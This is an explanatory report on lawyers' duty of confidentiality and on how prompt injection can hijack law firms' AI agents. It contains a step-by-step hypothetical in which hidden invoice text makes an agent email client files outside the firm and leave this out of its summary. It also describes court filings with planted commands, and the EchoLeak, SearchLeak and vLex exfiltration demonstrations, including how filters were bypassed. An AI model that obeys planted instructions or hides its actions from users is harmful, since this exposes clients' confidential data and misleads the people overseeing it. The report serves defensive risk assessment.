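# Lawyers' duty of confidentiality when AI agents can be hijacked to steal client data

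## What is a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, and how does it differ from privilege?

In the United States, a lawyer's duty of confidentiality is a professional duty to each client to protect all information relating to the client's representation, whatever its source. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are narrower. The privilege is a rule of evidence that stops a court from compelling disclosure of confidential communications between lawyer and client made for legal advice. Work-product protection protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation from disclosure to the other side. People often use "confidential" and "privileged" interchangeably, usually with little harm, but the difference matters when files leave a firm without anyone's permission.

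Client information can now also leak through AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over several steps and can use tools. Law firms are giving these agents access to email, client files and outgoing messages. Text planted in a document that an agent reads can make the agent send client information to an outsider.

### The duty itself

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template for lawyers' conduct rules, sets out the duty of confidentiality. Reed Smith's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints the Model Rules. Under paragraph (a), a lawyer may not reveal information relating to the representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or one of a short list of exceptions applies. Informed consent means that the client agrees after the lawyer has explained the material risks and the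 reasonable alternatives. The exceptions include preventing a death, obeying a court order and defending against a claim by the client.

Implied permission covers most everyday disclosures. A lawyer may concede a fact that nobody can properly dispute, and lawyers in the same firm may discuss a client with each other unless the client has told them to keep the information to particular people. The ban on disclosure extends to harmless-looking remarks from which a listener could work out the protected information. It begins when a lawyer agrees to consider taking someone on as a client, and it continues after the relationship ends.

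Paragraph (c) requires a lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of client information, and unauthorised access to it. A lawyer who made reasonable efforts has not violated paragraph (c) even if the information got out. Law firms had reason to worry about this long before AI agents. The law firm HWG (2019) quoted a Dallas Business Journal report that, over two years, four out of five corporate firms operating in Texas had experienced a cyber incident or data breach.

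### One memo under three protections

Suppose a manufacturer expects a supplier to sue it over a shipment of faulty valves, and the manufacturer's lawyer puts a four-page memo in the file. Page one records what the plant manager told the lawyer when the company asked whether it could withhold payment. Page two summarises the lawyer's interview with a delivery driver who works for neither company. Page three gives the lawyer's view of which of the supplier's claims would fail. Page four is about a separate matter, a warehouse the lawyer is helping the manufacturer buy, and records what the present owner paid for it, taken from the public land register.

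The duty of confidentiality covers all four pages, including page four, whose contents anyone can look up in the register. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, Model Rule 1.6(a) protects even information that is generally known or in the public record.

Privilege covers much less than confidentiality, and in this example it covers only page one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed them and other staff, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to a "control group", meaning the senior people who could act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because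 middle-level and junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs, and the privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly. On that reasoning, privilege covers the plant manager's account even though he or she does not run the company.

The privilege protects the communication, not the underlying fact. The supplier may ask the plant manager under oath when the valves failed, but may not ask what the plant manager told the lawyer about it. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who mistakenly cited the *Upjohn* distinction between facts and communications to seek the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. A lawyer's record of what a client said is still a record of a communication, even when it is full of facts.

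Pages two and three fall under the work-product doctrine. Privilege doesn't apply because the driver is not a client, but the lawyer interviewed the driver because a lawsuit was coming. Most federal appeals courts consider whether someone prepared the material "because of" expected litigation. Chief Judge Sentelle (2010), in *United States v. Deloitte LLP*, applied this test for the federal appeals court in Washington and noted that the Fifth Circuit uses a stricter one, under which litigation must be the primary motive.

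The supplier can overcome this protection under the federal *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. If the driver had died after giving a signed statement, the supplier might well meet that test. Page three is far safer, because a court that orders disclosure must still protect a lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories. The lawyer's own notes of the interview are closer to page three than to a signed statement. In *Upjohn*, the Court treated notes of oral statements as revealing the lawyer's thinking, and held that a showing of need and hardship was not enough by itself to compel their disclosure.

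In *Deloitte*, Dow Chemical's outside auditor, Deloitte, had written a memo recording a meeting with Dow's lawyers about possible tax litigation. The government argued that a document written by an outside auditor could not be Dow's work product. Sentelle disagreed, reasoning that protection depends on whether the document contains counsel's thoughts, developed in anticipation of litigation, not on who wrote it. The trial judge then had to separate the protected parts of the memo from the rest, as a judge would with a mixed document like the valve memo. By analogy, a summary of counsel's strategy drafted by an AI agent should be able to qualify as work product too, though *Deloitte* concerned human authors.

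The protections also bind different people. Confidentiality binds the lawyer both in and out of court, but gives the lawyer no power over the driver, the supplier or a thief. Privilege and work product protection limit what an opponent or a government agency can use a court's power to obtain in legal proceedings. If a court orders a lawyer to hand over the memo, the lawyer should raise every reasonable claim of privilege on the client's behalf. If the judge rejects those claims and nobody seeks review, an exception in Rule 1.6 lets the lawyer comply.

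Each protection also ends differently. Suppose the manufacturer gives the memo to its auditor at the auditor's request. The privilege in page one is probably lost, because voluntary disclosure ordinarily waives it, as Hinshaw's *DC Circuit Clarifies Scope of Work Product Protection* explains. Work-product protection is lost only if the holder voluntarily discloses the material to an adversary or to someone who will act as a conduit to one, and the court in *Deloitte* held that Dow had kept the protection for two documents it gave its auditor. The lawyer's duty of confidentiality survives completely, because the manufacturer's decision to tell one auditor does not free the lawyer to tell anybody else. These rules don't fit theft neatly, since nobody chose to disclose anything, and the holder's precautions then become important.

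### Who makes the rules, and who applies them

The Model Rules bind lawyers only as each state adopts them, usually through its highest court. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Order Adopting the Oregon Rules of Professional Conduct* (2004), for instance, replaced that state's older code from 1 January 2005. The American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) lists every state except California, which has since adopted rules that follow the same numbering and also imposes a duty of confidentiality by statute.

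States can adopt the Model Rule without copying its wording. The opening paragraph of the Missouri Supreme Court's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985) follows it almost word for word. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.6* instead forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" reveal a client's "confidence" or "secret". A confidence is privileged information, and a secret is other information that the client has asked the lawyer to keep or whose release would embarrass or probably harm the client. The warehouse price on page four could easily fall outside both definitions, so the first step after any leak is to establish which state's rules govern the lawyer.

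Each Model Rule also comes with numbered Comments, which guide interpretation but add no obligations. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the Comments to the state's rules and adding material on agents, according to *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct* by the court's executive officer (Navarrete, 2025). The State Bar's trustees approved a revised version of the guidance on 14 May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, reported in June that the proposed amendments were still under consideration and would change only the Comments, not the rules themselves.

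Ethics opinions, in which a bar committee publishes its interpretation of the rules, rank below the rules and Comments. The best-known one on this subject is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, on generative AI. Such opinions are not binding precedent, but courts and regulators often rely on them (Brotman, 2024, *August 2024 - Using Generative AI*). Ignoring an opinion does not in itself break a rule, but a lawyer who did so would be in an awkward position if a disciplinary authority later agreed with the committee.

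Judges, not bar committees, decide questions of privilege case by case, and in federal court they mostly apply the common law. The federal rule, reprinted in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), makes an exception for civil claims governed by state law, where state law also governs privilege. The valve dispute is probably an ordinary contract claim under state law, so even a federal judge would apply the state's privilege rules to page one, and those may differ from *Upjohn*. Courts also decide malpractice claims, in which a client sues the lawyer for careless work.

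Confidentiality is not the only professional duty that an agent can put at risk. Four others will matter:

- Competence (Rule 1.1): a lawyer needs the knowledge and skill the work requires, and a Comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.
- Communication (Rule 1.4): a lawyer must keep the client reasonably informed and explain enough for the client to make decisions.
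- Supervision of lawyers (Rule 5.1): those who run a firm must make reasonable efforts to see that its lawyers follow the rules.
- Supervision of others (Rule 5.3): similar responsibilities apply to nonlawyer assistance, including help from outside the firm.

### What an agent adds

A chatbot asked to summarise an invoice produces a summary and does nothing more until the lawyer responds. An agent told to deal with the same invoice might open the attachment, search the client files for the matter, update a ledger, and write and send a reply. The California court's letter defines agentic tools as programs that can plan and execute tasks towards a goal with little or no human intervention. In practice the line blurs, because vendors keep adding such abilities to products that began as chatbots. Whatever the product is called, a lawyer needs to know what the system can access and what it can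 do with that access.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a provider may train its system on what lawyers type or upload, or may share it with third parties. With a chatbot, a lawyer controls that exposure by choosing what to enter. An agent, however, may have standing access to the firm's email, document store and client files, and it selects material from them by itself. The State Bar also notes that a badly configured agent may disclose information across matters. Even if a client asked the firm to confine its information to two named lawyers, an agent working for the whole office could be searching it.

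Much early worry about lawyers' use of AI concerned false output, above all invented court cases, and the remedy was to verify everything before relying on it. Checking the text does little about an action the agent has already taken. An agent can summarize the invoice accurately and, during the same task, email a client's file to a stranger. Even a careful check of the summary would not reveal the email. The legal-software company Filevine concluded in the National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) that lawyers must control what such a system may do as well as check what it writes. Filevine has a commercial interest in the subject, but its reasoning does not depend on that interest.

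### Three questions from one leak

Suppose someone emails the manufacturer's law firm an invoice containing planted instructions. The firm's agent, which handles incoming bills, follows those instructions as if they came from the firm (an attack called prompt injection) and sends two clients' files to an outside address. One is the manufacturer's file, which contains the valve memo. The other belongs to a company planning an unannounced takeover. No court or disciplinary body appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers have to apply settled rules to new facts.

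The state's disciplinary authority would decide whether the firm's lawyers deserve discipline, usually with the state's highest court having the final say. They would ask whether the lawyers met their professional duties, judging by the circumstances at the time, not the outcome. Any sanction would depend on factors such as whether the violation was wilful, how serious it was and whether the lawyers had committed earlier violations. Lawyers can be disciplined even if their clients lost no money, and a reprimand would not compensate clients who did.

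Privilege comes up only if somebody tries to use the stolen material in a legal proceeding. If the memo reaches the supplier, the judge in the valve lawsuit will have to decide whether the supplier may use page one and, separately, whether it may use pages two and three. The judge's decision does not punish the lawyer or compensate the client, and a finding that the firm met its obligations to its regulator would not settle whether the supplier may use the memo.

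Civil courts decide whether a client is compensated. A client suing for malpractice generally has to prove that the lawyer fell below the standard of care and that this caused a loss. Breaking a conduct rule does not by itself establish the claim. The rules published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch repeat the ABA's position that the rules are not a basis for civil liability, but that a violation may be evidence that the lawyer breached the standard of care. Compensation may be the only issue that matters to the takeover client. It has no lawsuit in which to argue about privilege, and it could still lose more than the manufacturer if news of its plan drives up the target's share price.

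## How can a planted document make a law firm's AI agent send out client files?

The language model inside an agent receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts come from someone authorized to instruct it, so anyone who can get a document in front of the agent can try to direct it. Whether that puts client files at risk depends on what the agent can access and where it can send data.

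### Instructions and documents in one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. In an agent, ordinary software assembles that sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the firm's settings, the user's request and the text of any email or file the task involves. If the model outputs a command, such as one to run a search or send an email, the software carries it out, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. The software repeats these steps until the task is done.

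A sentence planted in an attachment reaches the model in much the same form as the firm's own instructions. According to the programmer Simon Willison, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), this is why models cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin. Developers can label outside text and train a model to give it less weight. This makes a hijacking less likely, but the model can still follow a planted instruction in some cases, and an attacker only needs to find one of them.

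Older software had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites ran them. Programmers can largely prevent this by requiring each input to fit a fixed format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that this defence does not carry over to natural language, which has no fixed format to check against. For example, an invoice might include the instruction "Pay within 30 days to the account below", which a billing agent should do something about. A human bookkeeper knows that a supplier has the authority to ask for payment but not for another client's file, and no rule about wording captures that judgement.

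Prompt injection is "indirect" when the planted text is in material the system reads while working, rather than in a message the attacker types into it. Reddy and Gujral cite a 2023 demonstration by Greshake and colleagues in which hidden text on a web page overrode a chatbot's rules. Indirect injection matters most to law firms because the attacker needs no account on the firm's systems.

People often can't see the planted text. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF and pay little attention to their colour, size or position. White type on a white background therefore reaches the model like any other text, as does type that is too small to read or placed beyond the edge of the page. The minority of systems that work only from an image of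 the page would miss it. Sagin suggests copying everything in the PDF into a plain text editor, where the hidden words show up.

Hiding the text helps the attacker but is not essential. If an agent processes invoices overnight, nobody may be reading them. An attacker can also write the instruction as an ordinary business request, which a person skimming the page would overlook.

### What a theft needs

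A hijacked model can always produce a bad answer, but it can send client data to an attacker only if the system around it allows that. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that together let an attacker take data: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

Law firms can hardly avoid exposing an agent to text written by outsiders. Much of what lawyers read comes from people whose interests conflict with their clients', including the other side's documents, witness statements and expert reports. Keeping the agent away from incoming email and letting it read only the firm's own files does not help much, because those files are full of documents that outsiders wrote. A planted instruction could sit in a folder of the opponent's disclosed documents for months before an agent opened it.

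Law firms usually buy an AI agent because it can work with private data. An agent that drafts letters needs to read the correspondence, and one that answers questions about any matter needs access to all of them. The agent often has the same permissions as the person using it, which in a small firm may cover nearly everything.

The ability to send data out is the condition that firms are most likely to misjudge. An email tool obviously provides it, but so does a chat window that displays pictures from the internet. To show a picture, the browser contacts the address where the picture is stored, and an address can contain information. If planted text gets the model to write a client's data into such an address, the browser sends the data out when it tries to load the picture. This happens without anyone pressing "send", even if the agent cannot send email.

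Removing any one of the three closes this route to theft, though other harm remains possible. An agent that cannot send data outside the firm could still give a lawyer a distorted summary or, if it can edit records, alter a record. An attack on an agent with all three can still fail, because the model has to follow the planted text. How often models do so depends on the product and its defences.

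### The invoice example

A more detailed version of the earlier invoice attack shows how the three conditions combine. Suppose a ten-lawyer firm uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent can read the billing inbox, search all the firm's matters and send email. The firm has ordinary reasons for granting these powers. Invoices arrive by email, they can relate to any matter, and suppliers expect a reply.

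Client A is in a lawsuit. Its file holds a settlement memo in which A's lawyer recorded the terms A said it would accept and assessed the weak points in A's case. Client B, in an unrelated matter, has given the firm medical records.

1. Someone emails the billing address a PDF invoice in the name of a supposed expert witness. The PDF contains no malicious program, so the firm's virus scanner finds nothing.
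2. The agent opens the PDF, because handling invoices is its job. Its software extracts all the text, including several lines in white type, and adds it to the sequence that already holds the firm's instructions.
3. The hidden lines present the collection of certain client documents, and their delivery to an outside address, as part of processing the bill. The model treats this as part of its task.
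4. The model issues a search across the firm's matters. The document system checks the agent's permissions, finds them in order and returns A's settlement memo and B's medical records.
5. The model writes an email to the outside address and attaches both documents. The mail system sends it, because the agent has permission to send email.
6. The agent enters the invoice in the ledger and gives the bookkeeper an accurate summary of the amount and the due date. The summary doesn't mention the email.
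7. A's opponent later obtains the memo. Nobody at the firm knows who sent the invoice or how the memo travelled from the outside address to the opponent.

The attacker did not steal a password or break into a server. The document and mail systems worked as designed. They checked whether the agent had permission to act, but could not check who it was acting for.

A criminal could try the same trick on a human bookkeeper with a forged email, and law firms have dealt with that kind of fraud for years. But a bookkeeper who received an expert's bill along with a request for an unrelated client's medical records would have good reason to be puzzled, and could ask a colleague. The agent can find the records and email them before anyone looks at the inbox.

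Client B has no connection with the invoice, the supposed expert or A's lawsuit. B's records left the firm only because the agent could search every matter, when it needed at most the one named on the invoice.

Every step works in this example. A real attack could fail at several points, for instance if the model did not follow the hidden lines or if the firm required a person to approve each outgoing email.

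### Hidden text in court filings

The people whom courts have caught planting instructions in legal documents wanted to influence cases. None of the reported filings tried to take data.

The leading American example is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, representing himself, filed a motion for default in the Connecticut Superior Court. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that the top and bottom of the document contained a second message in 4-point white type. It instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against Elliott as an error to be corrected.

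Judge Walter M. Spader Jr., rather than any software, caught the hidden text. He noticed unusual white space while reading the docket on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). He warned Elliott about concealed text and ordered him to explain, but Elliott then hid more text in new filings. The blog Alston Privacy reports that these later passages were nonsense and contained no further instructions to an AI model. Elliott told the court that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen and that the later messages were a joke. Spader did not find this credible.

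On 6 August Judge Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, requiring him to file on paper. Berman, in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes Spader's reasoning that this was the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and that it left Elliott free to pursue the case. Bush and Gray say the ruling appears to be the first American decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a court. The hidden text had no effect because the court does not use AI to review filings, but Spader punished the attempt, comparing it to a private communication with the judge that the other side could not see or answer.

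The part of Spader's opinion most relevant to client files is his distinction between bad output and manipulated input. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people who use AI in their filings to verify its output. Spader pointed out that such a rule does not cover someone who corrupts the input, and relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He also saw that the problem extends well beyond courts, writing that in litigation "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output."

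Spader added that lawyers must know and review what they feed into AI systems as well as what comes out. A client whose files had leaked might well quote that sentence against the firm. But it was a remark in passing, since Elliott wrote the hidden text and the case did not raise the question of what a reader's lawyer must do to detect it.

Spader drew support from a Brazilian decision made three months earlier. In May 2026 the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, Pará, found hidden white text in the opening petition of an employment claim. The text told any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or US$16,000, and reported them to the bar. Brazilian law allows up to 20%. As in Connecticut, the instruction had no effect. The defendant had not appeared, so nobody had drafted a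 defence for it to weaken. The court held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had put the command into a filed document.

A likely target of this attack was a law firm's AI tool drafting the response, since contesting a petition is the job of the defendant's lawyer. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* supports this reading by quoting a translation of the ruling that names AI used by the opposing party as well as AI used by the court, though commentators often describe the attack as aimed at the court's own AI.

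Accounts differ on who spotted the hidden text. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* (2026) relies on a statement from the regional labour court that built Galileu, the AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts. According to that statement, Galileu detected the text, alerted the judge and blocked the text from being processed. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed oddities in the document and changed the colour of the type, and adds that Brazilian courts generally rely more on human review than on technical filters. Lee and Wood treat the case as proof that screening works. But the evidence for that comes largely from the screening tool's developer, and the command was crude, written in capital letters and addressed by name to artificial intelligence.

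More cases followed in Brazil. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported in June that an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba had refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 against a lawyer over suspected hidden commands. In July the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) recorded a similar sanction in Bahia, again after Galileu flagged the text. Freitas and Ramalho's *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição* (2026) reported on 1 October that a Supreme Federal Court justice had fined a defence lawyer for using a hidden command. By then the courts of Minas Gerais had warned judges about the technique in a technical note, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). So lawyers do plant instructions in documents that other lawyers will read, some at considerable professional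 risk.

### A demonstration on a legal research tool

Evidence that planted text can lead to theft comes from security researchers, who attack products to get them fixed. One of those products is Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers from vLex, a legal research company that the practice-software firm Clio bought for $1 billion. PromptArmor, which monitors the security of AI products for the businesses that buy them, published its findings on Vincent in December 2025.

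PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a document with a fake witness quotation in white type at the bottom. The quotation contained web-page code. A user uploaded the document and asked Vincent, vLex's AI assistant, to list the direct quotations in it. Vincent included the fake one in its answer, and the user's browser ran the code as part of the vLex page. A copy of the vLex login screen then covered the chat, and whatever the user typed into it went to the attacker.

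Vincent had done what the user asked. The attack relied on a faithful answer and a browser that ran code from that answer, so the planted text did not need to override anyone's instructions. Warning the model to ignore instructions in documents might therefore have made little difference here.

PromptArmor demonstrated the false login screen and also ran its own code in the user's browser, where the code could display the user's session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Because Vincent stored its chats, such code could run again each time someone opened the conversation. PromptArmor warned that an attacker could also steal those cookies, act as the user and reach client data on the platform, or extract data without a click, but it did not report doing any of this. It said its findings did not indicate that an attacker could run code on vLex's servers or take one customer's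 data from another customer's account. vLex made repairs in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before PromptArmor published its findings.

Lee and Wood compare Vincent with the Connecticut and Brazilian filings and conclude that whether an injection is harmless or dangerous depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it and on what the system can do with the model's output. The second factor seems the better guide for a firm choosing a tool. Vincent was a research assistant that could not send email, but an attacker could still have used it to steal a lawyer's password.

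### Two demonstrations on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many firms that have never bought a legal AI product use Microsoft's office software. Its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can draw on a user's email, calendar and documents. In 2025 and again in 2026, researchers found a way to make it leak this data.

Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, announced the first flaw, EchoLeak, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). It is the closest public parallel to the invoice example, because the attacker only had to send an email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve both the email and internal material. The instructions planted in the email then caused Copilot to put sensitive details from that material into the address of a picture in its answer. When the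 employee's device tried to load the picture, it sent those details to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences at each stage, and Aim Labs got past them one at a time:

- A filter looked for planted instructions in incoming text. The email read like a normal request to a human colleague, so the filter let it through.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers. It failed to recognise a less common way of writing them.
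- The browser refused to load pictures from unapproved sites. One of Microsoft's own Teams services was on the approved list, and it would fetch an outside address on request.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a firm that had checked only for that ability would have thought it was safe.

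Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and Aim Labs and Microsoft made it public in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that it worked against a product businesses were using. Microsoft reported no evidence that any criminal had used it.

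A year later Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed a second flaw. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link instead of a document. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it. It also contained the text of a search request. When the victim clicked, Copilot treated that text as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of a picture.

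Copilot had a safeguard that made such pictures harmless, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture by then. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server.

The example in the disclosure extracted only the title of an email, though titles sometimes contain login codes. Varonis says the same method could reach anything the victim could open through Copilot, including meeting notes and shared files. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored its severity 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

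SearchLeak is weaker evidence than EchoLeak about planted documents, because it requires a click, and a firm could in principle train its staff not to click. But it is stronger evidence about how data gets out, because it worked after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. Both attacks sent the data out inside the address of an image, through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Each fix closed a particular route, but Copilot still read outside text and private files together.

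### No confirmed theft from a law firm

None of the three incidents that Lee and Wood found on the public record in August 2026 was a theft of client files. As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft from a law firm through a hijacked agent appears to have come to light since then. The invoice example combines steps that have been publicly documented only separately. Litigants have planted text in documents meant for other people's AI tools, and researchers have used a single email to draw private data out of a widely used assistant.

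That is only weak reassurance. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. A successful theft would also be easy to miss. EchoLeak left the victim with little more than a broken image. In the invoice example, the only traces are one message in the agent's sent mail and a search in the document system's log, both made with valid permissions. A firm that never examined those records might learn of the theft only when its client's opponent turned out to know confidential information.

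## Which safeguards limit the damage, and how well do they work?

No known safeguard guarantees that a model will ignore planted text. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security advice for software developers, ranks this kind of attack, called prompt injection, first on its list of ten risks. LLRX, an online journal on law and technology, quotes OWASP as saying it is "unclear if there are foolproof methods of prevention". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the problem. The website SuperAlign advises assuming that an agent will eventually obey a malicious instruction if the attacker is patient and the instruction looks legitimate in context.

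Better models and filters make planted text less likely to hijack an agent, but a firm still has to plan for when it does. Client files then stay safe only if ordinary software outside the model limits which files the agent can open and where it can send them. All of these safeguards make the agent less useful to some degree.

### Screening documents and training models

Before its agent reads a document, a firm can compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. This would expose the white type used in the Connecticut and Brazilian filings. Deleting all invisible text could leave the agent with nothing to read in a scanned PDF, because scans often have an invisible layer of recognised text that makes them searchable. Software can instead read an image of each page and flag any differences from the stored text, but this takes longer and makes mistakes on poor scans.

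Planted text in plain view is harder to detect, because the software has to judge what the words mean. Vendors do this with classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes" that inspect whatever a tool returns, such as the text of an email, and flag anything resembling a planted instruction before the model acts on it.

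Legal documents are hard for such a classifier to screen. In a request for production, for example, one side in a lawsuit tells the other to search its files and deliver documents to an outside lawyer. A classifier strict enough to catch an attack written in the same style would also hold up a lot of ordinary legal mail. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter because it was worded like a request to a colleague.

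Developers also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions and continue with the user's task. This places little burden on the user, and results are improving even for cheap models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A firm with thousands of invoices to process might well choose such a model.

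Models' resistance to prompt injection is improving unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves. A lawyer takes this risk when copying an opponent's letter into the chat window.

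### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's September figures for Fable 5.1 are unusually detailed. The company has since released a successor, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. "Computer use" means the agent operates a screen with a pointer and keyboard, much as a person would.

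| Test of Fable 5.1 | Design | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 tries | Not reported |
| Coding, trained attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, trained attacker | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
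| Web browsing | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The known attacks come from public competitions in which Gray Swan, a security company, invites people to hijack AI models. Gray Swan built the test with several developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and kept the attacks that worked on many models. The test covers theft of private data, among other harms. On the same test, the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was hijacked within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and most others between 24% and 53% of the time. A firm buying a legal product should therefore ask which model it uses.

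A fixed list of attacks becomes a less reliable test over time. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5, an earlier Claude model, succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September report, which used 670 additional attacks, reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against familiar attacks and still fail against new ones.

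For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan used Shade, software that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it would later attack, which is an advantage most real attackers lack, and Anthropic treats this stronger version as a stress test rather than a forecast. Still, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, even with the probes switched on.

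Part of the reason is that Fable 5.1 often wasn't the model answering. When a separate filter suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's software passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. Invoices and witness statements should trigger the hacking filter much less often than code does, but the model named in a contract may still not process every document.

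The ranking of settings by safety has also changed within a year. The newsletter writer manveerc notes in *The Prompt Injection Problem* that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never succeeded in coding but succeeded on the first try 8% of the time in computer use, with every safeguard on. By September, Shade did best in coding, so a firm shouldn't put much weight on a claim that one kind of agent is inherently safe.

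Figures from other developers are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish and found that the four companies test different things, in some cases grading a safety filter on a public benchmark instead of the whole product in use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attacker types into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrives through tools and outside content. A law firm's agent faces attacks through outside content. None of these tests used a law firm's document system, so the numbers give only a rough idea of the risk to client files.

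### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Even a success rate well below 1% can be dangerous, because an attacker can try more than once. LLRX gives an example in which a firm's defences stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attacks, so the chance *p* that one attack succeeds is 0.0001. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 attacks, this is about 63%.

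| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

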